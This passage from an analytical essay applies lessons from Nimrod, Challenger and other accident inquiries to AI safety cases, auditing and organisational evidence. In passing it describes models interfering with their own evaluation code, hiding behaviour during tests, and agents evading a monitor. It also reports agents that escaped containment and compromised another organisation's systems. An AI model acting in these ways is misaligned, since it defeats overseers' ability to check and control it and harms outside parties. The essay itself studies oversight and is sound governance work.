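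Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man because engineers continue to evaluate a safety-critical system until it goes out of service. The MOD's current guidance supports them. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* has sections on periodic review, on revising the safety case and reissuing the report, and on safety cases throughout a project's life.

A later review answers only part of the point, because Bowen and colleagues are also concerned with what a company tests before release. Suppose a company has good evidence that its model cannot help with a cyberattack even without safeguards. Its argument about cyberattacks is then complete, and the definition of a safety case does not require the company to test the safeguards as well. If the evidence later proves wrong, nobody will know how well the safeguards work.

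A regulator can close this gap by requiring several independent layers of protection, which nuclear engineers call defence in depth. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) added this principle to its guidance on safety cases. Both sides could accept such a rule, which would require a developer to test its safeguards even if it believed they were unnecessary.

Feakins and colleagues suggest that Bowen and colleagues may have got their impression from AI safety cases. That guess could be right, but the disputed passage refers to a military standard.

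### Who writes it, and who can use it

Haddon-Cave based his advice on authorship and length on what he had seen of consultants. He described firms that wrote at great length to justify their invoices and give a report a "thud factor". In some, secretaries prepared the safety cases. He recalled Lord Cullen's view, from the Ladbroke Grove rail inquiry, that a safety case need not detail every risk if it points to the methods and to where readers can find the details. A study Cullen commissioned found that employees who helped write a safety case would feel that it was theirs and be more committed to it.

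When Haddon-Cave called for safety cases to be written in-house, he meant by the regulator and the armed services, not the manufacturer. The AI proposals keep the work in-house almost by default, but they give it to the developer. Buhl and colleagues have the developer write the safety case and count its expertise as an advantage. An AI company often both builds the model and runs it, so the author also has a product to sell.

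The advice about operators has had less effect. Clymer and colleagues include the contractors who review a model's flagged outputs in their description of the system to be assessed. These contractors see what users try, as the mechanics at RAF Kinloss saw the fuel leaks, but they have no stated role in writing the safety case. Feakins and colleagues call for closer collaboration between safety engineers and AI researchers, which would improve the argument's structure but might not involve the people who do the daily work.

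The best example of a usable safety case comes from the AISI post. After somebody publishes a new jailbreak on social media, an incident team checks whether the safety case covers it and whether the safeguards are still sufficient. This is close to the "living" document that Haddon-Cave wanted. The team would need access to the safety case at short notice and would have to find the relevant claim quickly.

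The AI proposals also avoid giving trivial hazards the same attention as disasters. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. This focus on catastrophes could let a company keep its safety case short by leaving out the early signs of a larger problem.

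Feakins and colleagues accept that through-life safety cases occasionally become long because they cover the whole system as well as its components. Lucas Teixeira and colleagues, cited in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, hope that safety cases will help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. These groups need different amounts of detail, so a document that tries to satisfy all of them is also likely to be long.

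The problem has persisted in the nuclear industry. ONR devoted an appendix of its guide for inspectors to the Nimrod Review's list of shortcomings and traps. Yet according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, a government review in November 2025 still described the sector as preoccupied with paperwork at the expense of real safety. That finding concerns regulation in general, so it does not prove that safety cases were to blame. But at a meeting the following June, practitioners from several hazardous industries discussed how new requirements accumulate while nobody removes the old ones, which could affect safety cases too.

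Regular updates can make a safety case longer. Each new version of a model gives the developer a reason to add claims and test results, but removing an old claim requires someone to take responsibility for saying it no longer matters. A company that updates its safety case every few months therefore needs someone in charge of it with the authority to delete material, and a short, current report for the people who have to act on it.

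## Organisations and whole systems as causes of accidents

Haddon-Cave and Leveson disagreed about safety cases, but both traced accidents to budgets, contracts, incentives and interactions between working parts, as well as to parts that break. A company can keep its safety case short and current and still get the facts wrong because its staff are too rushed or too divided to find the right ones. Most AI safety cases so far are about the model, but a developer applying this lesson would also have to present evidence about its own organisation.

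### Evidence about the product, the process and the organisation

Product evidence, such as a model's test scores, is about the system itself. Process evidence is about how people built and checked it. Organisational evidence is about whether the company's management, incentives and culture allow people to do that work properly and act on what they find.

| Kind of evidence | Example from the Nimrod | Example from an AI company |
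|---|---|---|
| Product | How often the fuel couplings leak | How well the model does on cyberattack exercises |
| Process | Whether engineers finished assessing hazard H73 | Whether the company tested the same version that it released |
| Organisation | Whether the project team had the time and staff to read BAE's reports | Whether the safety staff can delay a release |

Process and organisational evidence help a reader decide how much to trust the product evidence. A reviewer who knew that BAE had planned the Nimrod work badly and rushed it would have had good reason to check its leak rate against the maintenance records.

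Organisational evidence can't replace the other kinds, though. A well-run team could still have missed the route that fuel took from the blow-off valve back into the aircraft.

### What the AI proposals ask about the company

In its 2024 post on safety cases, AISI lists the types of evidence it expects developers to combine. One type is "sociotechnical" evidence, which concerns people and institutions as well as technology and includes evidence about "organisation within the AI company". The post does not explain what this evidence should show or which claim it would support, so a developer could meet the request with an organisation chart.

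In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds, for example a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. The developer would present technical evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and could add operational evidence about its own information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies. The company would therefore have to justify its own conduct as well as its model. But operational evidence is hard to use with numerical thresholds. A good safety culture presumably lowers the risk, though nobody can say whether it lowers it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

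Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it.

One possible reason for the limit is that competent people following good practice may be enough for a weak model, while a dangerous model needs stronger technical proof. That would justify adding technical evidence, but not dropping organisational evidence. The type of argument also changes as models improve. With an inability argument, the company has little to do after the tests except watch for changes. A control argument depends every day on people who maintain the monitors, read the alerts and stop the model when something looks wrong. Feakins and colleagues are therefore probably right, and their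 point matters more now that some inability arguments no longer hold for leading models.

### Why product tests are not enough

Barrett and colleagues make a stronger demand in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In their third counter-case, against relying on product evidence alone, they describe four ways in which such an argument can fail, and consider any one of them enough to undermine confidence in it:

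- The company changes the model after testing it, without controlling the changes or repeating the tests.
- The testing software is faulty, or the model has interfered with it. A model that works inside the company may have access to the code that evaluates it.
- Commercial pressure overrides a safety judgement, because the company has no clear route for raising a concern and nobody with the authority to veto a release.
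- The people who produce the safety case lack the necessary skills, do not learn from incidents, or expect blame if they report one.

A developer could answer the first two with process evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a log of changes and an independent inspection of the testing software. The other two are about the organisation, and evidence for them is harder to judge. For example, Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's paper said to take its human baselines with "a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They think a proper system for ensuring competence would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence. They may be right, but the researchers noticed the weaknesses and published them, which a company that only wanted to look competent would not have allowed.

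The counter-case shows that the published argument leaves out the company, but not that the company is badly run. Still, a developer who accepted it would have to change the structure of the safety case by adding claims, for instance that the version in use is the one the company tested.

### Where context enters the BIG argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) propose a safety case structure that covers more than the model. BIG stands for balanced (safety is weighed against other ethical principles), integrated (social and technical claims are combined) and grounded (in established safety practice). They cite the Nimrod Review on the risk that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise, and they cite Leveson among the critics who see little evidence that safety cases work.

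They draw the argument in GSN, as a set of smaller arguments that support one another:

- Ethics: the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
  - System: the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside the context its designers defined.
    - Model for a specific purpose: the model meets the safety requirements that come from the system argument.
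    - General-purpose model: the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

The safety case covers context mainly at the system level. The writer has to define where and how people will use the system, identify the hazards there, and turn them into requirements for the model. This context includes the organisation that uses the system. For an automated passenger ferry, for example, the writer would have to consider whether there are enough staff to support the automated functions.

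One example comes from intensive care. A hospital's written procedure requires nurses to have a prescription before they give a drug by infusion. In an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the prescription later. An AI system that always required the prescription would follow the procedure exactly, but could delay urgent treatment. No part of the system would be broken, so this is the kind of accident that Leveson thinks engineers overlook when they search only for failures.

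In another example, researchers trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden large changes in dose can seriously harm a patient. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians made them in 3%. After the researchers changed the training to penalise these changes, the model's rate fell to 8%. Counting the changes and training the model to avoid them both depended on the clinical knowledge that they were dangerous. The system argument would still have to justify a rate more than twice the clinicians'.

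This approach is harder to apply to a frontier model because developers release the model before anyone knows all its uses. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not have them, and to assess the safety risk as soon as someone has defined a use. They observe that some so-called capabilities include assumptions about society. For example, a model that helps a non-expert make a biological weapon causes harm only if that person has the intention and the resources to use the help.

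The BIG argument gives better coverage of the organisation that uses an AI system than of the one that develops it. Its ethics argument includes claims about how developers built and supplied the system, such as why they selected particular training data. But none of the smaller arguments is specifically about whether the developer's managers would listen to bad news or postpone a profitable release. A developer with the Nimrod project team's habits could complete every part of the argument, and a hospital that relied on it would have little chance of noticing those habits.

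### What STPA can find that a capability test cannot

The search for hazards can also bring organisational causes into a safety case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) evaluates System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of examining how people, organisations and technology control one another. Mylius writes that the frontier AI companies have all published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, but that none describes in detail a structured way of finding hazards. He finds that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to thresholds, model tests and emergency procedures, or as a check on what they cover.

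An invented example, not from Mylius, shows the difference. Suppose a company lets an AI agent change the software in its data centres. Another model monitors the agent and sends suspicious changes to an engineer, who can block them. The hazard is that a harmful change reaches live systems without anyone examining it. An analyst who asks how each person's actions could be unsafe might find these scenarios:

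- The engineer approves a change too quickly, because managers judge the team by how many changes it clears in a day.
- The engineer does not block a change, because the screen shows "no alerts" both when the monitor has found nothing and when it is switched off.
- The engineer on duty at night sees the problem but has to wake a manager for permission to stop the agent.

A capability test might measure whether the agent can write harmful code or deceive the monitor, but the score would not depend on what the screen displayed or who had permission to stop the agent. The company could correct all three problems without changing the model.

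Testing can be part of the hazard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, in which agents that the company was still evaluating used a chain of exploits to escape containment and then compromised another organisation's live systems. A safety case that covered only the model's release would have come too late. An analyst using STPA would have to include the test environment in the diagram and ask who could stop an agent that escaped from it.

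Barrett and colleagues also recommend that reviewers obtain a model, such as Leveson's diagram of control relationships, of the setting in which the AI system will operate. A reviewer could then compare the developer's account of its own oversight with what staff say happens.

Mylius measures what an analysis can find, not how many accidents it prevents, which is also the main limit of Leveson's evidence. He also suggests that a systematic method would let language models do more of the analysis, which would ease the shortage of human experts. But a language model that worked only from official documents would analyse the company as they describe it, even where they are wrong. On the Nimrod, it would have repeated the mistake about when the duct was hot.

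### Auditing the company as a whole

Work on auditing has taken up the organisational lessons of accidents more fully than most safety case proposals have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check both a company's safety claims and its practices. They consider the company as a whole the most important thing to examine. Their reason is a mistake they call an "abstraction error", in which an auditor reaches a correct conclusion about one part and wrongly applies it to the whole. They give four common forms:

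- The auditor examines the main public product but not a riskier model that the company uses internally.
- The company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public service is secure, but thieves could steal the model's weights from the company's servers.

An auditor who examined the Nimrod part by part, for example, could have passed both the blow-off valve and the hot-air duct.

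Brundage and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster resulted from flaws in the reactor's design and from many human errors and violations of the operating rules, and conclude that auditors should examine company practices as well as technical systems. Their argument for independence relies on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

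The proposal has four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one AI system. An audit at the next level takes months. To compare the company's policy with its practice, the auditors interview staff in several departments and read release checklists and records of concerns raised with senior managers. They also check that the model in use is the one they examined, which would answer one of Barrett and colleagues' objections. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

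Organisational evidence therefore becomes substantial only at the second level, which most existing reviews have not reached. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first audits at the lowest level. They find that outside assessments of AI companies seldom cover safety culture. They also warn that financial auditors failed badly when most of their income came from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so their auditors could easily end up in the same position.

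For now this changes only the process, since the auditor's findings about the company go into a separate report. A developer could publish a complete safety case for a model without including any of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest research on an "organizational safety and security case", which would combine evidence about models, computing hardware and governance into one picture of a company's risk. If companies had to produce such a document, the lesson would also change the structure of the safety argument.

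### Following every rule and still drifting

Process evidence has a weakness of its own, which Barkett and colleagues illustrate with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, after seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and recorded it openly, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the launch, the engineers who objected had to prove that launching was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

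The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happens when people break a safety norm so often without disaster that the breach comes to seem normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Barkett and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies: pressure to release, confidence based on past success, safety information that does not reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards an accident. If so, a full set of signed approvals is weak evidence of safety, because NASA's managers also approved the Challenger launch through their normal procedures.

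Wasil and colleagues use the same accident to make a different point, that developers need to understand how their systems work. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident and described the damaged seals as "warnings that something is wrong". NASA needed that understanding, but it also had engineers who understood enough to object. A developer that learned only this technical lesson could employ excellent researchers and still overrule their objections.

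Barkett and colleagues recommend several changes to process. The people who can stop a release should not report to the managers under pressure to make it. Each safety objection should get a written answer. Before a release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly and work out which decisions could have led there. A company that releases a model in stages should need new evidence of safety to move to the next stage, not just an absence of trouble in the last one. This requirement would also change the safety argument, which could no longer use past success as its evidence.

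They admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting, because resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies could reflect either drift or learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether a company revises its policies in response to new safety information, which would indicate learning, or in response to competition, which would indicate drift. Anthropic's February 2026 revision fits both descriptions, since the company dropped its commitment to pause because of competition but also made risk reports a regular duty. Seeing a pattern would require many such revisions from several companies.

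### Whether culture can count as evidence

The main objection to organisational evidence is that a good culture is hard to demonstrate, and any company can appear to have one by writing a statement of values or sending its staff on a course.

A company's risk culture is hard to judge from its published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and eight scored 10% or lower for risk culture. Anthropic received 50%, and the assessors cite its commitment to regular compulsory training in information security as an example. On a separate measure, commitment by leaders, xAI received 50%. The assessors quote its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", though a careless company could write the same. The low scores show that most companies had promised little in public, but none of the scores show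 how staff behave.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned about "safetywashing", in which an organisation overstates its commitment to safety. It also pointed to "high-reliability organisations", which stay consistently safe in dangerous fields, as proof that a strong culture can prevent catastrophes. That evidence is of limited use to an AI company, because researchers recognise such organisations by their long safety records and no frontier AI company is much more than a decade old.

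*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a company cannot solve a safety problem by installing culture as if it were a component. Culture affects which precautions people think of and consider legitimate, but somebody still has to take them. A safety case that listed "strong safety culture" as a safeguard would therefore repeat one of the worst errors in the Nimrod safety case, which listed a fire suppression system that existed only on paper.

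The objection is convincing against broad claims about culture, but much less so against narrow claims about conduct. As with product tests, evidence is more useful if a badly run company would struggle to produce it. Such a company could easily write a policy that encourages staff to speak up, but would find it harder to produce two years of dated safety objections, with the replies and the resulting changes to releases, especially if an auditor chose which employees to interview about them. On the Nimrod, a reviewer would have learned more about the organisation by asking to see the independent safety adviser's letter of appointment than by reading the plan that required one.

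Companies could manipulate such records too. Staff might file trivial objections to make the system look healthy, or stay silent if they expected outsiders to read what they wrote. Reviewers may also think worse of a company whose employees report many problems than of one whose employees are afraid to report them. An empty record should worry a reviewer more than a long one with an answer to every objection.
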